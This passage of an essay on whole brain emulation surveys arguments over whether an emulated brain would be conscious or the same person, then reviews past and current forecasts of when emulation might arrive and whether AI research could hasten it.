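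Suppose that replacing a person's neurons one by one with artificial parts eventually removed their consciousness. It might vanish all at once, but then swapping a single neuron would switch off a rich experience, and no known law of nature has a jump like that. Otherwise it would fade. Halfway through the replacement, the person would see the bright red uniforms at a basketball game as faint pink, yet say and believe that they were bright red. This person would be rational and attentive but wrong about almost everything they experienced. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he rejects the assumption that the replacement would remove consciousness.

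Chalmers also argues that the copy would not have different experiences, such as seeing blue where the original sees red. He again starts by assuming that it would. If surgeons replace the brain a tenth at a time, at least one step must change the colour by an amount people can normally notice. The surgeons could install the replacement for that tenth as a backup circuit, with a switch between it and the original tissue. Flipping the switch back and forth would change the colour the person sees when looking at an apple, but the person would notice nothing, because the brain's organisation stays the same. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading, so he concludes that the copy would see red too.

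Opponents reject the premise that a rational, attentive person would notice such changes. Schwitzgebel (2010) argues in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* that introspection could miss a real change in experience if the front of the brain kept receiving the same signals. Chalmers replies that people are badly wrong about their experience only when something impairs their thinking, as when some blind patients insist that they can see. But everyone studied so far has had a brain made of neurons. The chips in Chalmers's thought experiment guarantee the same reports whether or not experience fades, so the usual reliability of such reports may not carry over.

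The argument also covers less than it seems to. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle could be true even if the laws of nature allow only neurons and similar cells to have the required organisation. The argument also doesn't cover a machine that matches the brain's abilities without sharing its organisation, such as one running the efficient programs that Moravec had in mind.

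### Simulating a process and producing it

The philosopher John Searle made almost the opposite case in 1999, when he reviewed Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books. He accepted all of Kurzweil's hardware forecasts for the sake of argument but said they had no bearing on consciousness. In his view, brains cause consciousness through particular biological processes, which a computer only models. He thought expecting a simulated brain to be conscious was the same mistake as expecting a perfect simulation of a stomach to digest a pizza.

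Searle argues that running a program can't by itself produce understanding or consciousness. In his Chinese Room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for answering questions written in Chinese. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand them. A computer following the same rules has nothing the man lacks, so Searle concludes that it wouldn't understand them either.

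Kurzweil replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that the man is only one part of the system, like a computer's central processor, and that the understanding belongs to the whole. He points out that he understands English although none of his neurons do. He also says he is proposing a "functionally equivalent" re-creation of the brain, not a mere simulation, and that a well-designed artificial stomach would digest the pizza.

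The example of an artificial stomach doesn't help Kurzweil much, because the stomach would work by applying real chemicals to real food. Searle accepts that artificial hardware could be conscious if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He objects instead to Kurzweil's claim that people will become software. He also complains that "functionally equivalent" is ambiguous, since a pocket calculator gives the same answers as he does but has no conscious thoughts.

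But Searle's comparison with digestion assumes that simulating consciousness wouldn't produce it, which is what he needs to show. A comment on the online post *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* points out that a simulated calculator really does add. Simulating some processes is therefore enough to produce them, and consciousness could be one of them.

Searle's opponents reject his premise that a running program only manipulates symbols. In a computer running an emulation, the voltages that represent one neuron cause changes in the voltages that represent another. Searle answers that voltages count as computation only because someone interprets them that way. But Chalmers's argument depends on which voltages affect which, and that stays the same however people interpret them.

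Searle and Chalmers also disagree about the patient whose neurons surgeons gradually replace with chips. Searle imagines the patient going blind and wanting to cry out, while hearing their own voice say that they see a red object. Chalmers objects that nothing in the brain could correspond to this panic. The remaining neurons are doing what they always did, and Searle surely wouldn't attribute the panic to the chips. This objection seems right, and it leaves Searle with the stranger claim that the patient goes blind without realising it.

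### The wiring of the computer itself

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed and has developed with Christof Koch and others, holds that consciousness depends on a system's physical structure. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, its supporters start with features they consider undeniable in any experience and work out what a physical system needs to have them. One such feature is unity, in that a person sees a whole scene rather than separate left and right halves.

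The theory measures unity with a quantity called Φ (phi). Roughly, Φ is how much of the parts' influence on one another disappears when the system is divided at its weakest point. For example, if two switches update every second and each copies the other's last state, cutting the links between them destroys that influence, so Φ is above zero. If each copies only its own last state, the cut makes no difference and Φ is zero. Φ is also zero for any network in which signals travel in only one direction.

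In integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the hardware, not on the neurons that a program represents. Each transistor in a conventional processor affects only a few others, and the same circuits update one model neuron after another. Tononi and Koch therefore conclude that a conventional computer running a perfect emulation would not have the brain's experience. Tononi says a simulation is "not the real thing" (Closer to Truth, *Tononi's Integrated Information Theory*). Under the theory, an electronic device would be conscious if its parts were physically connected like neurons and behaved like them.

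If surgeons replaced each neuron with its own chip, they would preserve the brain's physical connections, so Tononi's theory implies that experience would survive, as Chalmers also argues. Chalmers then imagines tiny people doing the work of the neurons and gradually taking over one another's jobs, until one person does everything with the help of written records. He thinks the system as a whole would still be conscious. A processor that updates billions of model neurons in turn is in much the same position as that last person, but Tononi's theory implies that the experience would be lost.

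Opponents reject the premise that experience is identical to a certain kind of physical cause-and-effect structure. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in 2014 that a large enough grid of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. His answer is consistent with his theory, but many people will take it as a reason to doubt the theory.

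Φ is also practically impossible to calculate for a brain, because the calculation requires finding the weakest of all the possible ways to divide it. Even a worm's 300 neurons can be divided into two groups in about 10⁹⁰ ways.

### Does consciousness require life?

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, defended biological naturalism in his 2025 paper *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. He defines it as the view that only living things can be conscious, though not necessarily all of them are.

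He first questions whether artificial neurons could replace real ones. Computer designers separate software from hardware, but evolution didn't do this for brains. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals by drifting through cell membranes, so artificial neurons would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Besides carrying signals, some spikes may help protect the neuron that fires them from harmful chemicals. If chips can't reproduce all this, the patient's behaviour will change, and Chalmers's argument assumes that it won't. That may be true of chips inside a living brain, but a software emulation could in principle include simulated nitric oxide, though this would take more computation.

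Seth's positive argument is that experience arises from staying alive. On his account, perception is the brain's best guess about what causes its sensory signals. Some of these guesses are about the inside of the body, such as its blood pressure, and help keep it within safe limits. He thinks emotions and moods depend on these guesses about the body. Every cell also maintains itself by constantly rebuilding its own parts. A computer doesn't rebuild itself, and just as simulating a storm wouldn't make it wet, simulating a cell's chemistry wouldn't make it alive.

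His opponents can accept all the biology and still reject the premise that self-maintenance is part of what makes up experience. Self-maintenance may only keep the brain running, as the heart does by circulating blood. A person needs that blood flow to stay conscious, but a mechanical pump can supply it instead.

Seth notes that every conscious thing we know of is alive, but they all have nervous systems too, so this doesn't show whether consciousness depends on being alive or on having a nervous system. Kleiner adds in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. Seth doesn't insist that consciousness requires carbon-based life, and says he may be completely wrong.

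These views imply very different things about when a conscious emulation could arrive:

| View | Accurate emulation on ordinary computers | What else a conscious emulation would need |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | conscious, if the copy is detailed enough | nothing |
| Searle | no reason to think it conscious | hardware with the brain's power to cause consciousness |
| Tononi and Koch | lacks the brain's experience | hardware with the brain's physical pattern of cause and effect |
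| Seth | probably not conscious | a machine that is in some sense alive |

A date for accurate emulation is also a date for conscious emulation only on Chalmers's view. If Tononi and Koch are right, FLOP/s are the wrong thing to extrapolate. Even spiking chips like those in Hala Point may not support consciousness, because their circuits also update many model neurons in turn. Nobody can predict when the requirements in Searle's and Seth's rows will be met, because they have no price trend or unit of progress.

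### A scan that leaves the original alive

Suppose a future scanner can map every synapse without harming the brain. Anna has her brain scanned and goes home, while an emulation of it, which we assume is conscious, starts running on a computer. Both remember Anna's childhood and her drive to the clinic.

On the psychological-continuity view, a later person is Anna if an unbroken chain of memories, intentions and character traits links that person to her, and the chain has the right kind of cause. The emulation seems to qualify, and so does the woman who went home. But if both are the Anna who walked in, they must be the same person as each other. They plainly aren't, because one is at home and the other is in a computer, and they will soon have different memories.

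Defenders of this view usually add that continuity preserves identity only when it doesn't branch. The emulation would then be Anna if the scan had killed her, but since she survived, it isn't. It seems odd for the emulation's identity to depend on what happened to somebody else.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit discusses a similar case, in which a machine sends a person's replica to Mars and leaves the original on Earth. He concludes that what matters in survival is psychological continuity rather than identity, and that one person can have this continuity with two successors. If he is right, a destructive scan would be about as good for Anna as ordinary survival, even if the emulation isn't strictly her. Continuity also comes in degrees, so an emulation that lost half her memories would preserve less of what matters.

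Others think the copy is someone else, because a person is a particular living brain or body. The harmless scan makes this view attractive. If the technicians offered to kill Anna painlessly once her emulation was running, she would probably refuse, and a destructive scan seems to differ only in when she dies. Parfit would say that her fear is natural but mistaken.

Searle asks what would happen if there were a thousand copies. If they were copies of Anna, they couldn't all own her house or be married to her husband. A court could decide who gets the house without determining which copy, if any, is Anna.

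In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil says that "we will be software, not hardware" and that people will become immortal by making frequent backups. In a panel discussion in Partisan Review, he imagines his own copy waking up in a machine, recalling his childhood in Queens and declaring that the technology works. But he doesn't think the copy's claim settles the matter. In his 2001 essay, he admits that he would object if someone told him, after a successful scan, that nobody needed his old body any more.

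He therefore prefers gradual replacement, in which artificial parts take over the brain's work a little at a time without creating a second person. He argues that the body constantly replaces its own material, and that a person is a pattern that persists through such changes, like the shape of water flowing around a rock.

Replacing neurons gradually is less frightening, but it isn't clear that it makes a difference. The finished artificial brain could be identical to one built quickly from a scan. Surgeons could also keep the neurons they removed and reassemble them, leaving both an original and a copy. People who think identity depends on the brain's pattern have no obvious reason to care about the speed, while those who think it depends on the living brain may see gradual replacement as killing the person slowly.

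Gradually replacing the brain's neurons would also need different technology from scanning. Replacing 86 billion neurons over ten years would mean fitting about 270 artificial ones every second, inside a working brain. The forecasts for scanning preserved tissue don't cover when that might be possible.

### A missing or generic body

A brain spends decades adapting to one body, and an emulation would suddenly have a different one. A generic virtual body might have arms of the wrong length, or send the wrong signals about hunger, heartbeat and hormones. These differences could alter the emulation's movements, moods and perhaps its personality, although it might adjust if it can learn. Kurzweil told the same panel that his copy would soon become depressed without a body, but he expects bodies to be easier to replicate than brains.

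People with locked-in syndrome, usually caused by a stroke in the brainstem, are awake and aware but can often move only their eyes. They remain the same people, and when Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues surveyed long-term patients in 2011, most said they were happy. So neither consciousness nor identity seems to depend on being able to move. But these patients still have a beating heart, a gut and hormones, and many can feel their limbs. Their cases suggest that an emulation could manage with a crude virtual body. They can't show that a brain needs no body, and they don't refute Seth's view that the body has to be one that can die.

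### What an experiment could settle

Experiments could settle many questions about function. Researchers could test whether replacing an animal's neurons with artificial ones changes its behavior. They could also ask an emulation about events that only the original person knew of, and give it different virtual bodies to see how much its moods change.

Researchers can also test theories of consciousness on people. Integrated information theory implies that neurons that happen to be silent still contribute to experience, but would stop contributing if a drug disabled them, even though they are equally quiet in both cases. An experiment might check this by asking people what they experience. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a large test of this theory and a rival one, and the results contradicted important predictions of both.

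Such tests rely on people's reports, which are much less use for an emulation. Bayes' rule shows why:

odds after the report = odds before × P(report if conscious) ÷ P(report if not conscious)

An accurate emulation would say that it is conscious because it copies the processes that make people say so. It would say this whether or not it felt anything, so the statement doesn't change the odds that it is conscious. Chalmers's switch has the same problem. He says someone could in principle install it and try it, and predicts they would report no change. He admits that this wouldn't be proof but thinks it would be hard to dispute. But anyone who believes that experience can change unnoticed would predict the same report.

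Tests are even less help with identity. An experiment could measure how many of Anna's memories the emulation has, but people who agreed on every measurement could still disagree about whether it is her. Asking the emulation of the first volunteer to undergo a destructive scan wouldn't settle the question either, because an accurate emulation would remember lying down in the scanner and say that it survived, whether or not it is the same person.

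## What forecasters expect, and how earlier dates fared

Several early dates for a working brain model have passed or are about to, so anyone can now check how they turned out.

### Markram's ten years

In July 2009 Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, told a TED conference in Oxford that scientists could build a model of the human brain within ten years. Since 2005 he had led the Blue Brain Project, which was modelling small pieces of rat cortex on a supercomputer.

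Nobody had such a model in 2019. The largest detailed model Markram's team had published by 2015 covered about 31,000 neurons in roughly a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. They had no connectome for that tissue, so they generated the wiring from rules about which cells tend to touch. According to Schons, the project's partial rat models eventually reached 4.2 million neurons. That is about 2 percent of the neurons in a rat's brain, and a human brain has 20,000 times as many neurons as the largest of those models.

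Markram lacked both the computing power and the data he needed. Summit, the fastest supercomputer of 2019, could do about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, one seventieth of what a human brain model with five compartments per neuron would need. The first wiring maps of a cubic millimetre of mammalian brain were not released until 2021.

The European Union took up a similar goal in 2013, when it launched the Human Brain Project with Markram among its leaders and a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow aims and management. After outside mediation, the project changed its leadership and shifted its focus from simulating a whole brain to building shared tools and databases. It ended in 2023, having spent about €600 million. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, computers designed for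 spiking networks, and models of individual patients' brains to help surgeons plan epilepsy operations. These are useful, but none is close to what Markram had predicted.

Anyone asking for a billion euros has a reason to promise quick results. The same caution applies to Schons because he also wants large new programmes, although he proposes to start with animals small enough to map completely.

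### Kurzweil's models of every region

Soon after *The Singularity Is Near* came out, Kurzweil told Computerworld that, conservatively, he expected accurate, detailed simulations of every brain region by the late 2020s. He also said that two planned Japanese supercomputers would reach his figure of 10¹⁶ calculations a second by 2010. The K computer reached it in 2011, so his hardware forecast was off by about a year.

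Kurzweil's forecast for brain models still has a little over three years to run, but it will almost certainly fail. No region of the human brain has a very accurate, detailed model. For mice, the Allen Institute could point in May 2026 only to models of certain regions. One of these, its model of visual cortex, originally had many synapses in the wrong places. Models of the whole human brain either average over large regions or use guessed wiring, so Kurzweil could say that they simulate all the regions, but not that they are both accurate and detailed.

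Kurzweil based the date on a claim that the amount of data about the brain doubles every year. Figures in Schons's essay for Asimov Press show slower growth in recording capacity. In the 1980s, electrodes sampled perhaps five cells 200 times a second, which is 1,000 readings a second. Optical methods now sample a million cells about 20 times a second, which is 20 million readings a second. (Schons calls this a thousandfold gain, but his numbers give a 20,000-fold gain.) Capacity has therefore doubled about 14 times in forty years, or about once every 2.8 years. Yearly doubling would have produced a trillionfold gain. Kurzweil meant all the data that scientists collect, which also grows when more laboratories start recording, but extra laboratories can't make up a difference that large.

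Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 is separate from his forecast for brain emulation. In 2005 he expected brain research to supply much of the software, but engineers have since built very capable AI without it, so the lack of brain models isn't evidence against the 2029 date. If a computer passes his Turing test by 2029, he will have been right about the date but largely wrong about the method.

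### A survey of neuroscientists

Neuroscientists as a group expect emulation much later than Schons does. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory, and 279 had presented at a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

The researchers defined an emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causal structure so closely that its behaviour is indistinguishable from the original's. They asked by which year an emulation of at least one worm, mouse and human would have existed. Respondents gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 percent confident. The medians were:

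| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The human dates are less precise than they look, because respondents had to choose from a fixed list. The list ran in ten-year steps from 2025 to 2095, then jumped to 2125, 2150, 2200 and "never". Someone whose best guess was 2112 had to answer 2125.

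Some of the answers also seem inconsistent, because respondents appeared more confident that a human would be emulated than that emulation is possible. The researchers asked whether an emulation that reproduces an animal's long-term memories could in theory be built from a complete structural map of its brain plus detailed recordings of its cells. The median probability was 62 percent, and it fell to 40 percent if the recordings came only from other members of the species. Yet the median respondent was 90 percent confident that somebody would have emulated a human by 2200. However, medians for different questions needn't describe the same person, and respondents may have had a looser kind of emulation in mind when they gave dates.

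Respondents were both uncertain and divided about whether a well-preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some memories. Their estimates of the probability clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent, so few were close to the median of 41 percent. Those who had published on memory gave a lower median than the others, 30 percent against 50, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

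Only 12 percent of the memory researchers and 7 percent of the conference group responded. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so strong views about emulation probably didn't influence who responded. Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which promotes research on preserving people after death. If this biased the survey, the dates would probably be optimistic, but 2125 is not an optimistic date.

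### Forecasts of other things

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts in February and March 2025, including AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. They asked about "digital minds", meaning any computer systems that can have subjective experience and whose capacity for welfare is at least roughly as high as a typical human's. The experts' median probability that one would exist was 20 percent by 2030, 50 percent by 2050 and 65 percent by 2100.

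Respondents expected the first digital mind to be an AI system based on machine learning, so their 2050 date is not a forecast for brain emulation. They did think brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience in principle. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. But they report that a larger survey of AI researchers, and one of the American public, found the same median date of 2050 for AI with subjective experience.

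A more direct forecast of emulation comes from Metaculus, a site that combines probabilities submitted by its users. In October 2025, its question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) had a median answer of November 2073, from 173 forecasters. The site gave a range of 2042 to 2207, which normally covers the middle half of the combined forecast.

In Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), 434 forecasters put the chance that emulation will come before other kinds of human-level digital intelligence at 1 percent. Under the full terms, given in Metaculus' *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*, an emulation counts only if it is based on a real brain's wiring and is functioning, lasting and sane. If neither kind of system exists by 2060, the question has no winner. The 1 percent is therefore a forecast about which comes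 first, and is of little use for judging whether emulation will happen.

Two play-money markets with very few traders show how unreliable small groups can be. *Will a successful human brain uploading technology be developed* gives a 10 percent chance of uploading that preserves memory and personality before 2040. *Will a human brain (mind) be successfully uploaded into a computer* gives a 42 percent chance by 2045, although its terms are stricter, since at least ten experts must endorse a claim that the person's consciousness and sense of self were transferred. The five extra years do not explain a fourfold increase.

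*Full digitization (not necessarily emulation) of a human brain by 2035* gives a 34 percent chance that somebody will scan a preserved human brain and reconstruct its wiring, including at least 90 percent of its synapses, by that date. This is much easier than emulation because the brain doesn't have to be run, but 34 percent still seems far too high. Nobody has done this for a mouse brain, and a human brain has 2,400 times the volume.

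### Why the dates differ by decades

The main forecasts for a human emulation cover almost eighty years:

| Forecast | What has to exist | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Schons, optimistic estimate | a convincing model of a generic human brain | late 2040s |
| Sandberg, main version of his model | a working emulation, if one ever arrives | 2064 |
| Metaculus | a human brain "successfully emulated in full" | 2073 |
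| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | a model whose behaviour is indistinguishable from the original's | about 2125 |

The forecasts differ partly because they predict different things. A generic brain model doesn't have to preserve anyone's memories, while the neuroscientists' definition requires a match with one original brain. Schons also assumes generous funding and no major setbacks. The neuroscientists weren't told to assume either, so their dates presumably allow for the possibility that the funding never arrives.

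Surveys about AI show how much wording can matter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews such surveys for the research organisation RAND. Language models wrote most of its text, and people checked it. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median for full automation of labour, which sounds similar, was 2116. Even with the definition fixed, changing the question's framing moved the median by ten to fifteen years. One common difference in framing is whether a survey asks for the probability of an event by a given year or for the year at which it reaches a given probability. Caviola and Saad did the first and Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues did the second, so their results would be hard to compare even if both had asked about emulation.

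Forecasts also depend on who is asked. People who work on emulation know the newest scanning methods better than most neuroscientists do, but they also chose the field because they thought it could succeed. Nobody has a record of correct emulation forecasts to show whom to trust. The first useful test comes in 2034, the year by which Schons expects a convincing emulation of a fly or larval fish. The median neuroscientist gives even a worm only a 10 percent chance by 2035. If Schons is right about the fly, the later dates in the survey will look too pessimistic.

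### Whether AI could shorten the wait

Most of the respondents in 2024 probably didn't assume that AI would soon be doing neuroscience. If it does, some parts of the work will speed up much more than others. Suppose a project takes time T, and AI makes a share p of it s times as fast. The new time is:

T_new = (1 − p)T + pT/s

The project can't take less than (1 − p)T, however large s becomes. Wellcome's plan for a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years, including five for imaging. Even if AI cut the time for every other step to zero, imaging would still take five years unless somebody bought more microscopes.

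*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* applies this reasoning to a human brain. An AI model helped with the rough calculations, so the figures need checking. It assumes that AI more capable than people already exists, that tracing and proofreading are essentially free, and that money is plentiful. The remaining steps mostly have to follow one another:

| Step | Time | What limits the speed |
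|---|---|---|
| Learning how neurons respond and change | 3 to 12 months | each batch of laboratory-grown neurons takes 1 to 3 months to mature |
| Scanning and emulating a mouse | 2 to 4 months | each correction takes weeks or months |
| Scanning a human brain | 2 to 4 months | chemical preparation alone takes several weeks |

These add up to between 7 and 20 months. The essay's own total is about six months at the most optimistic and, more realistically, over twelve, but its summary gives "several years".

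The steps look more like a minimum than a forecast. At the essay's rate of 16,000 microscope-years for a human brain, a scan in two to four months needs 48,000 to 96,000 microscopes, which nobody makes yet. At current prices for similar instruments, they would cost $8 billion to $24 billion, and factories would need time to build them. According to the essay, twenty electron microscopes "took" about four years to scan a mouse brain, but no one has scanned a whole mouse brain at that resolution, so this can only be a projection. The schedule also ends once the human brain has been scanned and reconstructed, which leaves out testing. The essay's projected top speed for emulations is five times normal, so checking that one stays sane for a simulated year would take at least ten more weeks.

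Even so, someone who believes AI will come first can also believe emulation will come soon. The author expects human-level AI within twenty years, and probably within five to ten. If emulation followed a few years later, it could arrive in the 2030s, before Schons's date.

Forecasters on Metaculus don't seem to accept this. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets put human-level AI in the 2030s, so the median forecast of 2073 for emulation is roughly forty years later. Perhaps the forecasters think the laboratory work will remain slow, or that nobody will pay for it. Many of them may also not have reconsidered an old question as their expectations about AI changed.

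The wait may be closer to one year or to forty, depending largely on how much new biological data an emulation needs. AI could reduce that need by predicting a neuron's activity from its structure. Schons compares this with Whisper, a program that learned to transcribe speech by training on 680,000 hours of recordings matched with text. A similar program for brains would train on pieces of tissue whose activity researchers had recorded before mapping the wiring.

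But researchers first have to collect those examples. Schons suggests recording two cubic millimetres in each animal for about ten hours before mapping them, and thinks the cost could fall to between $500,000 and $5 million per cubic millimetre. He can't say whether such a program would start to work after 100 or 10,000 hours of recording from a cubic millimetre. Better AI might learn more from each example, but it would still need recordings of every type of cell.

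Computer simulations of molecules could replace some experiments. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that, with current methods, learning the rules of plasticity this way costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement as growing and testing real neurons. The author expects AI to improve the simulations more easily than it can speed up cell growth. If that happened, the longest step in the schedule would take less time, though researchers would still need at least one batch of real neurons to check the results.

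Evidence from late 2026 suggests that AI is already speeding up software research. Anthropic reported in September that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. Also in September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, an independent test by Kirgis and colleagues in July, was less encouraging. AI agents worked on two unpublished research questions and did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results.

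Progress like this should help with tracing neurons and fitting models. It is much weaker evidence that experiments on tissue will speed up, because an AI company can test a new idea on its own computers within hours, while a neuroscientist may have to wait months for cells or animals to grow.

### Who would pay for it

The essay puts spending on emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, compared with hundreds of billions for AI. A small share of AI spending could transform the field, although hiring and training enough people would take years. Schons thinks moving from a mouse to a human brain would take about twenty years if costs fell at the rate of Moore's law, but less than a decade if they fell as fast as DNA sequencing costs did. Large orders for microscopes and chemicals would make the faster rate more likely.

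Success in AI could also remove a commercial reason to build emulations. The essay estimates that running one would cost about $40,000 an hour, 40 to 200 times as much as hiring a well-paid professional. If the price of computing halves every 1.7 years, that cost would fall to a professional's rate of $200 an hour in about thirteen years. But AI systems would get cheaper too, and they don't have to copy the brain's inefficiencies.

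Safety concerns might also discourage funders. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that partial success would be dangerous, because extracting useful AI methods from brain research is easier than finishing an emulation. On this view, solving anywhere from 5 to 95 percent of the problems would make things worse. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring human-level AI forward by only about a day. That is a guess, but a small effect seems reasonable because the AI industry now advances mostly without neuroscience.

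Demand might instead come from medical researchers, or from people who want to survive as emulations and don't care whether an AI could do their job more cheaply. In June 2026, 41 forecasters on Metaculus' *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated* gave a median cost of $5,306 for an hour of the first emulation's experience. This is hard to reconcile with the site's date of 2073. Even if the price of computing halved only every 2.5 years, an hour that costs $40,000 today would cost about nine cents by then. The first emulation would cost thousands of dollars an hour only if it needed some 60,000 times as much computing as the essay assumes, or if computing got cheaper much more slowly.
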